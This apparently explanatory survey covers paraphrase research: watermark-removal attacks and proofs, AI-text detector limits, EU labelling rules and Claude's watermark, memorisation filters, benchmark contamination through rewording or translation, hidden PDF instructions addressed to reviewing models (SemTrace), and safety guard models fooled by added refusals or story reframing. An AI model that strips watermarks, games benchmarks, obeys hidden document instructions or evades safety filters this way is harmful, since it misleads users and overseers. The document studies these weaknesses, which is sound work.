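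The proof starts from the fact that an attacker may not need a paraphrase. For example, a student who needs an essay to hand in will accept any essay without a watermark that would get the same grade.

The good answers to a prompt can be pictured as points on a map, with a line between two points whenever a small edit turns one answer into the other. The watermarked answer is one of these points. The attacker repeatedly makes a random edit and keeps the result only if it is at least as good as the original. This process is a random walk, and after enough steps, the chance of being at any particular point no longer depends on where the walk began. The secret key influenced only the starting point, so the final text has no connection to the key, and the detector flags it no more often than it flags unwatermarked text.

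Suppose a text has 20 places where either of two words would do, and the watermark has put the favoured word in all 20. Each step of the walk picks one place at random and chooses its word again by a coin flip. After t steps, the expected number of favoured words is

10 + 10 × 0.95ᵗ,

which is 13.6 after 20 steps and 10.5 after 60. Unmarked text would average 10. In real text the choices depend on each other, so a walk can take far longer to forget its start.

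The theorem rests on five assumptions.

| Assumption | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The attacker can tell whether an edited answer is at least as good as the original. | Attackers who can't judge the work, such as someone who needs a legal opinion and can't tell a sound one from a plausible one |
| From any good answer, a random edit keeps the quality with at least some fixed probability. | Prompts with a single right answer, such as a set of equations to solve (a watermark has no room there either) |
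| Small edits can lead from any good answer to any other without passing through a bad one. | Good answers that form separate islands |
| The walk doesn't move in a fixed cycle. | Edits that alternate forever between two groups of texts |
| For any fixed text, few of the possible keys would make the detector flag it. | Watermarks that flag a large share of innocent text, and AI-text detectors that have no key |

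In the basic version of the theorem, an attack on a watermark with false positive rate f succeeds with probability about (1 − f)/2, or 45% if f is 10%. The probability is halved because this version assumes a connected map only for answers of at least median quality, which guarantees success for only about half of the starting texts. If the map is also connected at lower quality levels, success approaches 1 − f, and detection falls to the false positive rate. The number of edits grows with the time the walk takes to become nearly independent of its starting text, and the theorem does not limit that time.

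Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on 200-token news passages. The average detection score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for KGW and from 8.2 to 1.5 for Unigram. Both final scores are just under 1.645, which corresponds to a 5% false positive rate. GPT-4, as judge, only slightly preferred the original passages to the edited ones. The small model that made the edits could not have written passages as good itself, since GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked text to the small model's own writing in all 40 comparisons.

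The walk preserves quality but lets the meaning drift, so the theorem is less relevant to someone who must keep the content, such as a person disguising a copied article. If the attacker accepts only faithful edits, the walk stays among paraphrases of the starting text. The key helped choose that text, so the paraphrases may still carry information about the key, and the proof fails. This gap in the proof doesn't help a token watermark, which most thorough paraphrases destroy anyway. But a watermark placed in the meaning of sentences could in principle survive every faithful paraphrase without contradicting the theorem.

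### Do real walks forget where they began?

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested two of the theorem's requirements: that the influence of the starting text on the walk fades reasonably quickly, and that the attacker can judge quality. They had a large open model answer prompts about education, journalism and creative writing under three watermarks: KGW, SIR and Adaptive, which marks only the tokens where the model had many plausible options. They then ran walks with seven editing methods, from replacing single words to paraphrasing whole documents.

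To test whether the walk removed all traces of its starting text, they took two answers to the same prompt, ran a walk from one of them, and asked a language model which of the two the edited text came from. If no trace remained, the model would be right half the time. Even after 1,000 steps of single-word editing, it was right in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and two stronger models resolved the remaining 53 cases.

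Passing this test is harder than removing a watermark, though. A story that has lost every favoured token may still have a plot that a model can recognise. In the same experiments, editing sentence by sentence pushed 75% of the SIR texts below the detection threshold, although their origins were still recognisable. The walks had clearly not reached the state that the proof relies on, but some had removed the watermark anyway.

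Harel-Canada and colleagues tested automated judges against human ratings of 795 edited texts. The best judge scored 77.4% on F1, a measure that penalises both approving bad edits and rejecting good ones. Over a walk of several hundred steps, such a judge has many chances to approve bad edits, and the damage accumulates.

The attack removed the watermark in 26.1% of cases, averaged over all 21 combinations of watermark and editing method. Human reviewers found that many of these texts had got worse, which lowered the average to 10.5%. The rates ranged from zero for several combinations to 49% for sentence-level editing of SIR texts. The review was small, with ten volunteers and at most 20 texts per combination.

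The experiments count against the claim that attackers could easily meet the theorem's assumptions with the models of 2024 and early 2025. They don't refute the theorem, which only describes what happens if those assumptions hold. The island assumption also looks doubtful. Harel-Canada and colleagues ask how anyone could turn *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* by small edits without producing an incoherent mixture along the way. But an attacker only has to reach some unmarked text, which may be much closer to the original. Zhang and colleagues expect better models to make judging easier, and newer models are probably better judges than those behind the 77.4% figure.

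The 10.5% figure is also a poor guide to how well watermarks survive in practice, because a random walk is a clumsy way to rewrite a text. Gumma and colleagues found that a larger model that rewords the whole document removes token watermarks far more often. The theorem doesn't cover attackers who have an unmarked model as good as the watermarked one, since they could use it to write a fresh answer.

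### The limit on detectors without a key

An AI-text detector such as GPTZero has no watermark key to test for, so it relies on differences between machine and human writing. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) calculates how well any such detector can perform for a given difference. The paper measures the difference by the total variation distance, V, which is the largest gap, over all possible sets of texts, between the probability that a machine's text falls in the set and the probability that a human's does. V is 0 if machines and humans write identically and 1 if their texts never overlap.

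The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most V. Applying this limit at every threshold gives

AUC ≤ 1/2 + V − V²/2.

If V is 0.2, the AUC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, and at a 1% false positive rate the detector can catch at most 21% of machine texts. Even if V is 0.9, which raises the AUC limit to 0.995, the detector must miss at least 9% of machine texts at the same false positive rate.

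Nobody knows V for ordinary writing. Sadasivan and colleagues say it is hard to estimate, though their simulations and estimates suggest that it shrinks as models improve. The bound also gives a minimum for V based on a detector's results. If a detector catches 90% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate, V must be at least 0.89 for the kinds of text in the test. V would differ for other writers and other models, and someone can deliberately lower it by training a model to imitate a particular group of people.

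This limit mostly does not apply to watermarks, because marked text is very different from human text to someone with the key. It does not apply to searching a company's records either. But repeated paraphrasing weakened both methods in Sadasivan and colleagues' tests. It cut detection of watermarked passages from 99.3% to 9.7% at a 1% false positive rate, and the accuracy of the record search from 100% to below 60%.

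Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the bound looks pessimistic only because it considers one text at a time. Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of a bot's social media posts and 40% of a person's, and their posts don't otherwise differ, so V is 0.2. From a single post, a detector held to a 1% false positive rate catches 1.5% of bots. From 100 independent posts, it catches about 95%, because the phrase appears in about 60 of a bot's posts and 40 of a person's, with a standard deviation of about 5. Detection is possible whenever V is above zero, but the number of samples needed grows with 1/V², so halving V means collecting four times as many posts.

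Both results are correct, and which one matters depends on how much text the checker has. A platform investigating a suspicious account may have hundreds of posts. A teacher often has one essay, and a chatbot may have written only a few paragraphs of it. A longer essay helps, but its sentences share a topic and a style, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent samples. Pooling a student's essays helps only if the same source wrote all of them.

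### Article 50 and the Code of Practice

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The rule has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until 2 December. Jarovsky (2026) confirmed that day in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the grace period had expired. Providers that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

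According to the law firm COBALT, companies don't have to mark text already in circulation before 2 August. The detailed rules for text are also fairly modest. Some press coverage overstated what the law would do. Jonniaux (2026), in *AI Act*, told French readers that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would have to sign everything they produce, and Gábor (2026), in *Életbe lépett az új uniós szabályozás, vége az AI-jal való trükközéseknek*, announced an end to trickery with AI.

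Those rules are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts finished in June 2026. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission says signatories can rely on the Code to show compliance, while other companies must convince national authorities that their own methods are adequate.

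For images and most other files, the Code requires two layers of marking: signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Signatories must apply it to free-form text longer than 200 tokens, although the Code allows it to be less reliable there than in very long text. The library notice is only about fifteen tokens long, so it needs no mark. The Code treats detectors that work without a mark as too immature to meet the legal standard, and makes them optional. Companies may also keep records of their outputs, but records alone don't satisfy the rule.

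The Code lists paraphrasing and "translation cycles" (round-trip translation) among the typical processing operations that a watermark should withstand. It doesn't name one-way translation, which removes a token watermark almost completely, though the list ends with "etc." Signatories must also assess deliberate attacks, such as attempts to remove or copy a mark.

However, the Code sets no minimum detection rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test their watermarks against internal ones, and the authorities can review the results. A company could find that its watermark usually fails after a paraphrase and still argue that nothing better is feasible. A regulator could point to SemField, which survives full rewrites far better than SynthID-Text. The company could reply that SemField's inventors tested it only on small models and that it needs much more computing. Article 50 explicitly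 allows for cost, which would give that reply some support. The theorem doesn't settle the dispute, because it concerns strong watermarking, which must resist every possible attack, while the Code asks for resistance to ordinary paraphrasing.

### Claude's watermark

Anthropic signed the Code in July 2026 and explained its plans the following month. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which the company applies worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to Europe. The watermark doesn't identify the user. It is sparse in code and factual passages, where the model often has only one correct way to continue.

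Anthropic says that light edits probably won't remove the watermark completely, but that a rewrite replacing every word will. It adds that one could then dispute whether the text is still AI-generated. That is a fair point if a person did the rewriting, but text rewritten by another model is still AI-generated, even though the watermark is gone.

The watermark shows who chose the words, regardless of who had the ideas. If a novelist writes a chapter in Hungarian and Claude translates it into English, the translation carries the watermark because Claude chose every English word. If Claude only corrects the novelist's punctuation, it may make too few changes for the watermark to be detectable. If Claude writes an article and a person translates it, the translation has no reliable watermark, even though all the content came from Claude.

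Anthropic's later help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, lists 19 models that now carry the watermark, including older ones that the December deadline covered. Six of the older models may not carry it reliably under some settings. The detector is in private preview for regulators, the media, researchers, educational organisations and similar groups, along with some business customers, so ordinary readers can't currently use it to check whether Claude wrote a text. The Code allows this restriction for text because a weak detector could mislead the public.

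### What a positive or negative result proves

A positive result suggests that Claude processed the text at some point, but it doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or only heavily edited or translated it. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) reports that this worries some users, and that a quotation from Claude can carry the mark into someone else's document. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that an outsider can also learn enough about a watermark from a model's outputs to forge text that tests positive.

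A negative result proves much less than a positive one. The text may come from another company's model, be too short, or have lost its mark through paraphrase or translation. Anthropic's two accounts give no detection rates, but the rates Schäfer and colleagues measured for SynthID-Text on a small model show how much these limits matter. Suppose a teacher tests 1,000 essays, 200 of them written by a watermarked model, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the other 800.

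| What the students did to the 200 machine-written essays | Share detected | Chance that a flagged essay is machine-written | Chance that an unflagged essay is machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.9% | 96% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrased them | 35.1% | 90% | 14% |
| Translated them into German | 1.6% | 29% | 20% |

Before any test, a given essay has a 20% chance of being machine-written. If the students paraphrased, a positive result is still fairly strong evidence of machine writing, but a negative one lowers the chance only to 14%. If they translated, a negative result leaves the chance at 20%.

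A teacher would also need to check for watermarks from several companies, since each detector recognises only its own company's mark. The Code requires signatories to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, which will make this easier. But each extra detector adds another chance of a false alarm, as each extra language does for STEAM.

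## Can copied text be recognised after rewording?

Someone who has the original can often recognise a reworded copy, and so can software that compares meaning. But some AI developers rely on software that compares sequences of words, which misses most rewordings. Models can therefore recite memorised text in slightly altered form, and reworded test questions can end up in a model's training data. Comparing meaning catches more copies, but it also flags text by people who had the same idea independently.

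### Filters that block verbatim copying

Language models memorise some of their training text and can reproduce it, which is a problem if the text is a copyrighted novel or somebody's home address. One defence is a filter that compares the output with the training data. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, for example, let users block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code.

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a stricter filter to see how much a perfect one would achieve. The software rejects any token that would complete a ten-token sequence that recurs in the training data, and the model has to choose another. The software stores these sequences in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that sometimes gives a false alarm but never misses a stored sequence. The Bloom filter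 for 800 gigabytes of training text takes up only 1.6 gigabytes.

The filter blocked every exact copy it was designed to catch, but the models still reproduced memorised text with small changes. A model that had memorised the library notice could write "since" instead of "because", which would leave matching runs of only eight and five words, so a ten-word filter would let it through. The models in the study misspelled words, adjusted punctuation and swapped "and" for "&". Copilot got past its own filter with similar changes, and it also reproduced well-known code with the variable names in another language.

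When Ippolito and colleagues counted close matches as well as exact ones, they measured up to twice as much memorisation. They chose the cut-off for a close match by looking at examples, and warn that it could count too many cases or too few. Matching shorter sequences would catch more altered text but also block common phrases.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, measured how much copied text an exact-match test misses. They gave a model 50 tokens of a training text and estimated the probability that it would reproduce the next 50, allowing up to five insertions, deletions or substitutions. They called a passage extractable if that probability was at least one in a thousand. For OLMo 2 32B, an open model, 1.42% of Wikipedia passages were extractable word for word and at least 2.57%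 with edits allowed. For passages written after the model's training, the rate was near zero.

The gap can be much larger for a single passage. An early Llama model had a 14% chance of reproducing one passage of *The Great Gatsby* exactly, but at least a 72% chance of reproducing it with at most five edits. With the much larger Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages from the novel became extractable only when edits were allowed, and for four-fifths of them the exact wording had no chance of appearing. An exact-match test would show no risk for those passages, although the typical edits only changed spacing, punctuation or spelling.

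Five edits in 50 tokens is still a strict limit. Even the light paraphrase of the library notice exceeds it, with two words changed in fourteen, so these figures exclude most of what people would call paraphrase.

### Copying a plot without the sentences

Copyright law has long covered more than exact wording. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures*, a 1930 case that American courts still follow, the court said that protection can't stop at the literal text, "else a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations".

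In *CopyBench*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) tested language models for this kind of copying, using 118 copyrighted novels. They gave each model the opening of a story based on an event in one of the novels and asked it to write an original story. Software then counted how many of the novel's main events and named characters appeared, leaving out characters already named in the prompt. A story was classed as copying if it passed a threshold of five events or three characters.

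Larger models did more of all three kinds of copying. Between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, near-exact copying rose from 0.2% to 10.5% of tests, character copying rose from 4.5% to 15.6%, and event copying more than doubled from 2.3%. Ippolito and colleagues' filter reduced near-exact copying but not the copying of events and characters.

The character count relies on exact names, so a model that renamed the hero would score zero no matter how closely it followed the book. The event count doesn't have this weakness, but it matched human readers less closely, with an F1 score of 0.76 compared with 0.96 for the character count.

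### Did a model train on the text?

An author may want to prove that a company trained a model on their book, even if the model never recites it. Tests for this, known as membership inference, mostly rely on the probability the model assigns to the book's wording. They may fail if the company paraphrased the book before training, because the model was not trained on the original wording.

Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, trained a small model on either original texts or paraphrases of them, then tested whether the originals could be detected as training data. Across five text collections, the average AUC of eight tests was 0.66–0.69 after training on the originals and 0.56–0.60 after training on paraphrases. At a 1% false positive rate, the strongest test detected 12% to 20% of the texts after training on the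 originals, but only 3% to 8% after training on paraphrases. On average, the models trained on paraphrases still answered questions about the material at least as well as those trained on the originals.

These figures come from a form of training that adjusts only a small set of added weights. When Ertan and colleagues retrained the whole model, the tests kept an AUC of 0.7 to 0.8 even after paraphrasing, so the trace doesn't always disappear. But it was weak evidence even before paraphrasing. When only the added weights were trained, the average test detected about one original text in twenty at a 1% false positive rate.

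### Reworded test questions

AI developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. If the questions leak into the training data (contamination), the score overstates what the model can do. Developers usually search the training data for word sequences that also occur in the benchmark and remove the matches.

A search for shared word sequences can miss a reworded question, as the mathematics benchmark MATH shows. Its test set includes "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?", and its training set includes "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" The two questions have no three-word sequence in common. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found 79 such pairs in MATH.

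They also trained models on reworded benchmark questions and then tested them on the originals. Scores rose sharply, although a check for shared ten-word sequences found none of the reworded or translated questions. This was a deliberately extreme case, since they trained the models on each question 16 times.

In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had models memorise benchmarks translated into seven languages, then tested them in English. Scores usually rose, more with European languages than with Asian ones. Some scores on a set of science questions fell, perhaps because the translations were poor.

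Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, got similar results with Arabic. All four of their models improved on the English version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. One started at 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may have come from learning the format. Results were mixed on a reading test that supplies the passage containing the answer.

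| Study | Model | Training copies | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | Reworded English | MMLU | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | Reworded English | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| Yao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Spanish | MMLU | 63.8% | 80.6% |
| Yao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | German | MMLU | 63.8% | 65.3% |
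| Abbas and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Arabic | MMLU | 57.7% | 69.0% |

Outsiders who can't see the training data have to test the model itself. One test measures whether the model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's questions in their published order than in a shuffled one, which it should not do if it never saw the file. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that this can't detect questions that entered the training data as paraphrases or one at a time. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, the test flagged one of 42 models trained on translations. At the 5% significance level they used, it would flag about two by chance.

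Yao and colleagues propose replacing the wrong answers to each question with correct answers to other questions. This makes the test easier for a model that can work out the answers, because many of the options no longer fit the question. A contaminated model has memorised all of the options as correct answers, so it has trouble choosing between them. Abbas and colleagues instead check whether a model gives the same answers in English, Arabic and French. Agreement rose from 9% to 80% in one model but only slightly in Mistral, whose English score had improved most.

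### How much reworded test material is in real training data?

The experiments above planted the contamination. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for contamination already present in the public training data of Olmo 3. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and 1% of the rest. They counted a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question. They used an embedding model to find similar texts and a language model to judge whether the closest ones were duplicates.

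Researchers found duplicates for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. The best standard filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

The 100% figure for MBPP is less alarming than it sounds. One MBPP exercise is to turn a list of lists into a single list. Programmers do this all the time, so there is no reason to think the matching training example came from the benchmark, although training on it can still raise the score.

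Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect by adding reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, to a training set. Three models trained on this set scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other half than models trained without the additions. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the comparison model got worse during training. The additions made up 5% of the training examples, because the researchers added versions of all 125 questions in that half at once, each at the rate they had estimated from real data. Adding reworded logic puzzles from another benchmark, ZebraLogic, gave no such benefit.

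If the MuSR result holds more widely, developers can't correct a score by deleting the leaked questions from the test, since the model also does better on the questions that didn't leak.

Developers' current methods vary widely. The makers of K2-Horizon, a family of open models, search for shared eight-token sequences, which *K2-Horizon* (2026) says will not find a paraphrased or translated question. Nvidia combines word overlap with embedding similarity and has a language model judge the likely matches, much as Yang and colleagues recommended. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), this removed 20,671 examples from the later stages of training. Those examples matched 6% of the benchmark questions.

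### Tortured phrases

In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) gave that name to the garbled terms that crude paraphrasing tools leave in scientific papers, such as "work process motor" for "workflow engine". They found the first examples by chance and used them to find more. By May 2021 they had a list of 30 phrases, which they searched for in a database of academic papers.

Cabanac and colleagues later built the Problematic Paper Screener, which automates the search and leaves the final decision to a person. Human review matters because some of the phrases have innocent uses. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025), an article about such practices with a garbled "random forest" in its title, predicts that the screener will flag it because it quotes so many of the phrases. Finding new phrases automatically is harder. The best method in *Detection of tortured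 phrases in scientific literature* (2024) found 87% of them, but 39% of the phrases it flagged were false alarms.

The number of flagged articles given in the first section is a poor measure of current practice, because it includes old papers and can keep growing as people add phrases to the list.

Fluent language models have probably removed tortured phrases from most newly reworded text, though the evidence is indirect. The models that Yang and colleagues trained on reworded questions did very well on the originals, which would be hard to explain if the rewording had garbled the technical terms. A drop in new tortured phrases would therefore be poor evidence that copying had declined, since it could equally mean that people were using better tools.

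### When the same meaning is not copying

Copyright generally doesn't cover facts and ideas, so anyone may read the library notice and tell a friend in their own words when the library closes. Plagiarism is a separate issue that concerns credit. Chen and colleagues explain that paraphrasing a source's facts without credit may be plagiarism but not copyright infringement, and that copying long passages may infringe copyright even with full credit.

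Two texts can also match in meaning because they describe the same event or solve the same common problem. Shared peculiarities, such as an unusual mistake or an odd selection of facts, are better evidence of copying because the second writer would have been unlikely to include them independently.

### SemTrace: planting a selection of facts

In *SEMTRACE*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) create this kind of evidence in advance. Their example is a conference that sends a paper to a reviewer and wants to know whether the reviewer gave it to a language model. The conference controls the paper but not the model, so it can't use an ordinary watermark.

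The method works in five steps:

1. Software extracts true statements from the paper and checks each one against the text.
2. It generates eight ordinary reviews of the paper to see which facts reviewers would mention anyway, and favours the rarer ones.
3. It arranges 24 facts in 12 pairs and assigns the paper a code that selects one fact from each pair. One pair might contain the number of datasets and the length of the training run.
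4. Invisible text in the PDF asks any model that reads it to mention the selected facts without changing its opinion of the paper.
5. An entailment model later checks which fact from each pair a review supports. It skips a pair if the review supports both facts, supports neither or is unclear.

The score is the number of pairs that match the code minus the number that don't. If 11 pairs are readable and 10 match, the score is 9. A review with fewer than eight readable pairs automatically gets −13.

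The evaluation used papers from two machine-learning conferences. "Detected" is the share of marked reviews above the threshold set before paraphrasing.

| Reviews | ICML 2023: AUC | ICML 2023: detected | ICLR 2024: AUC | ICLR 2024: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not paraphrased | 1.000 | 100% | 0.990 | 98% |
| Ordinary paraphrase | 0.880 | 68% | 0.960 | 92% |
| Paraphraser told to expect some watermark | 0.990 | 98% | 0.980 | 94% |

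The warned paraphraser did less damage than the ordinary one, but it had no information about the facts or the code, so its results don't predict what an informed attacker could do. More than 98% of the pairs that remained readable after paraphrasing still matched. Detection fell mainly because paraphrasing dropped or blurred facts, which left some reviews with fewer than eight readable pairs.

The averages also show that the code itself contributed little to separating marked reviews from unmarked ones. Marked ICML reviews had 10.76 readable pairs on average, all matching, and scored 23.76 points more than unmarked reviews. The unmarked reviews must therefore have averaged exactly −13, which means every one had too few readable pairs. The two groups could be separated by whether a review mentioned enough of the chosen facts, regardless of which fact the code had selected from each pair.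 The code would matter more for telling two marked copies apart or for judging an unusually detailed human review, but the experiment tested neither.

SemTrace also depends on the model obeying hidden instructions in a document. Developers have good reason to train models to ignore such instructions, because attackers can use them too. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues call their results preliminary. They tested one model, which wrote every review in a fixed format with a set place for each fact. And because the owner has to mark a document before sharing it, the method doesn't work for books that are already in circulation.

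## Can a safety filter judge meaning rather than wording?

Unlike a copy detector, a safety filter has no original text to compare a response with, so it has to recognise harm however the response is worded. Current filters do this unevenly. In the most detailed study of paraphrase, 36% to 75% of the responses that a filter had confidently scored as unsafe had at least one rewording that the same filter scored as safe, although few responses may have been confidently scored as unsafe in the first place. A more recent filter's output hardly changed when researchers changed the framing around a harmful text. Computer scientists have proved that no filter can catch everything, but their proofs rest on assumptions that ordinary paraphrase doesn't meet.

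### From a response to a verdict

Most guard models are themselves language models. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one from Meta, built on a 7-billion-parameter model. Its input contains a list of banned categories, the conversation, an instruction to assess either the user's message or the reply, and the required answer format. The answer begins with "safe" or "unsafe". Both words are single tokens, so the probability of that first token can serve as a score.

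Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, give the arithmetic. Before a language model picks a token, it assigns every candidate a raw score. If a is the raw score for "safe" and b the raw score for "unsafe", the safety score is

s = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

If a is 2.0 and b is 1.5, s is about 0.62. A system would show this response if it blocks scores below 0.5, but not if it blocks scores below 0.7. Wang and Li's software offers three settings, equivalent to cut-offs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A higher cut-off stops more harmful responses but also more harmless ones, so the choice is a matter of policy. Qwen3Guard, another family of guards, offers a similar choice for borderline cases, which it labels "controversial". According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), its strict mode treats them as unsafe and its loose mode as safe.

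If a paraphrase lowers a from 2.0 to 1.4, s drops to about 0.48 and the verdict at a cut-off of 0.5 flips. Moving the cut-off would change which texts are close enough to it to flip, but the score would still be just as sensitive to wording.

### How labelled examples teach style

Meta's testers labelled 13,997 prompts and responses by hand, and the developers used three quarters of them to train Llama Guard. Training adjusts a model until its answers match the labels. The model can use any feature that correlates with a label, whether or not it is the reason for the label. If every harmless example began with an apology and no harmful one did, a guard could classify them all correctly just by checking for an apology.

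In two widely used training sets for safety filters, almost all refusals are labeled harmless. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that WildGuardMix has 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. Half of these (10,651) are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". In the second set, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled harmful. This imbalance is consistent with how developers often collect such data. They get harmless responses from models with safety training, which tend to refuse, and harmful ones from models without it. The sets therefore give a filter few or no examples of responses that refuse and then provide the harmful content anyway.

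Feng and colleagues tested guards by adding a sentence of refusal to harmful responses and leaving the rest unchanged. WildGuard, trained on WildGuardMix, changed its verdict to harmless on 38% of the responses for at least one of three refusal sentences. Three control sentences that refused nothing had this effect on only 0.7%. Two guards trained on GR-Train changed their verdicts on 22% and 16%. Two others, whose training data contained a wider variety of safe responses, did so on 5% to 6%, about the same as with the control sentences. The guards differ in other ways too, so these results support the idea that training data explains the failures but don't prove it.

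The effect on WildGuard also grew as the refusal became more complete, from 5% for a two-word fragment to 21% for a full sentence. The guard therefore detects more than a keyword. It detects that the text expresses a refusal, but gives that too much weight against the harmful content beside it. Feng and colleagues reduced the problem without retraining by suppressing a small set of internal components associated with the shortcut. Across seven guards, the average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the guards that also label refusals still identified genuine refusals nearly as well as before.

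Other guards are much less affected by added text. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) placed fixed sentences before or after 600 published replies and compared the verdicts of eight automatic judges, including two guard models. A sentence claiming an educational purpose made Llama Guard 4 pass 12.3% of the harmful replies it had previously caught. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which reasons before it answers, never changed more than 1.2% of its correct verdicts, which is below the 1.5% rate at which its verdicts varied when the same input was repeated. When the added text changed the tone without making a new claim, the two most sensitive judges changed about 2% of their verdicts, and the other language-model judges changed at most 0.6%.

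GPT-4o-mini, a general chatbot model used as one of the judges, was the most easily misled. Adding a refusal flipped 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts. The rate fell to 1.7% with a shorter grading instruction that told it to ignore tone and assess only the usable harmful content. The model could evidently distinguish content from framing, but the first instruction didn't get it to do so reliably.

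In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. A human annotator who had not seen the original labels agreed with them on at least 99% of the rewrites. Three safety filters missed more of the harmful responses when they were rewritten as stories. The share missed rose from 12% to 36% for HarmBench's classifier, from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer than before but wrongly flagged more harmless ones. Bullet points made little difference. Because there were only 50 harmful responses, the largest of these changes amounts to 12 texts.

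WildGuard was the most accurate of the four before the rewriting, but it had six times as many misses with the story form. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) similarly found that judges which agree more often with people are not necessarily less sensitive to superficial features. A good benchmark score therefore doesn't show that a guard will stay accurate when text is reworded.

### What paraphrase did to six guards

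Pinneri and Louizos measured this directly on the larger and smaller versions of three open guard model families. They took their texts from ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting hate speech. A small language model wrote the paraphrases and checked their meaning, and its error rates are in the first section.

They sorted the original responses by safety score into confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous (between 0.25 and 0.75), and confidently safe (at least 0.75). They recorded a flip if at least one paraphrase of a response scored on the other side of 0.5 from the original. The last two columns of the table regroup the same responses by verdict alone.

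| Guard | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe | All scored below 0.5 | All scored 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.25% | 59% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.80% | 79% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.06% | 80% | 1.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.77% | 67% | 4.3% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.58% | 59% | 1.1% |
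| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.49% | 64% | 0.8% |

Rewording rarely got a safe-looking response blocked but often got an unsafe-looking one through, which is the opposite of how a safety filter should err.

The percentages in the first column may rest on very few responses, though. A rate of 75% could be three out of four, 60% could be three out of five, and 36% (35.71% before rounding) could be five out of fourteen. With five out of fourteen, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 65%. Low scores are also partly due to chance, so when nearly all texts in a collection score high, a paraphrase of one of the rare low scorers will tend to score higher than the original.

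Counting a flip whenever any paraphrase crosses the filter's threshold also makes the rates higher than the chance that a single rewording gets through. If each of ten paraphrases independently had a 10% chance of crossing, about 65% of responses would have at least one that did. The higher rate applies to someone who keeps trying, and the lower one to someone who happens to word something differently.

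The bands come from the guard's own scores, not from human labels, so some flips may have corrected false alarms. This matters most for ShieldGemma, which classified only about 48% of responses correctly on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human safety labels.

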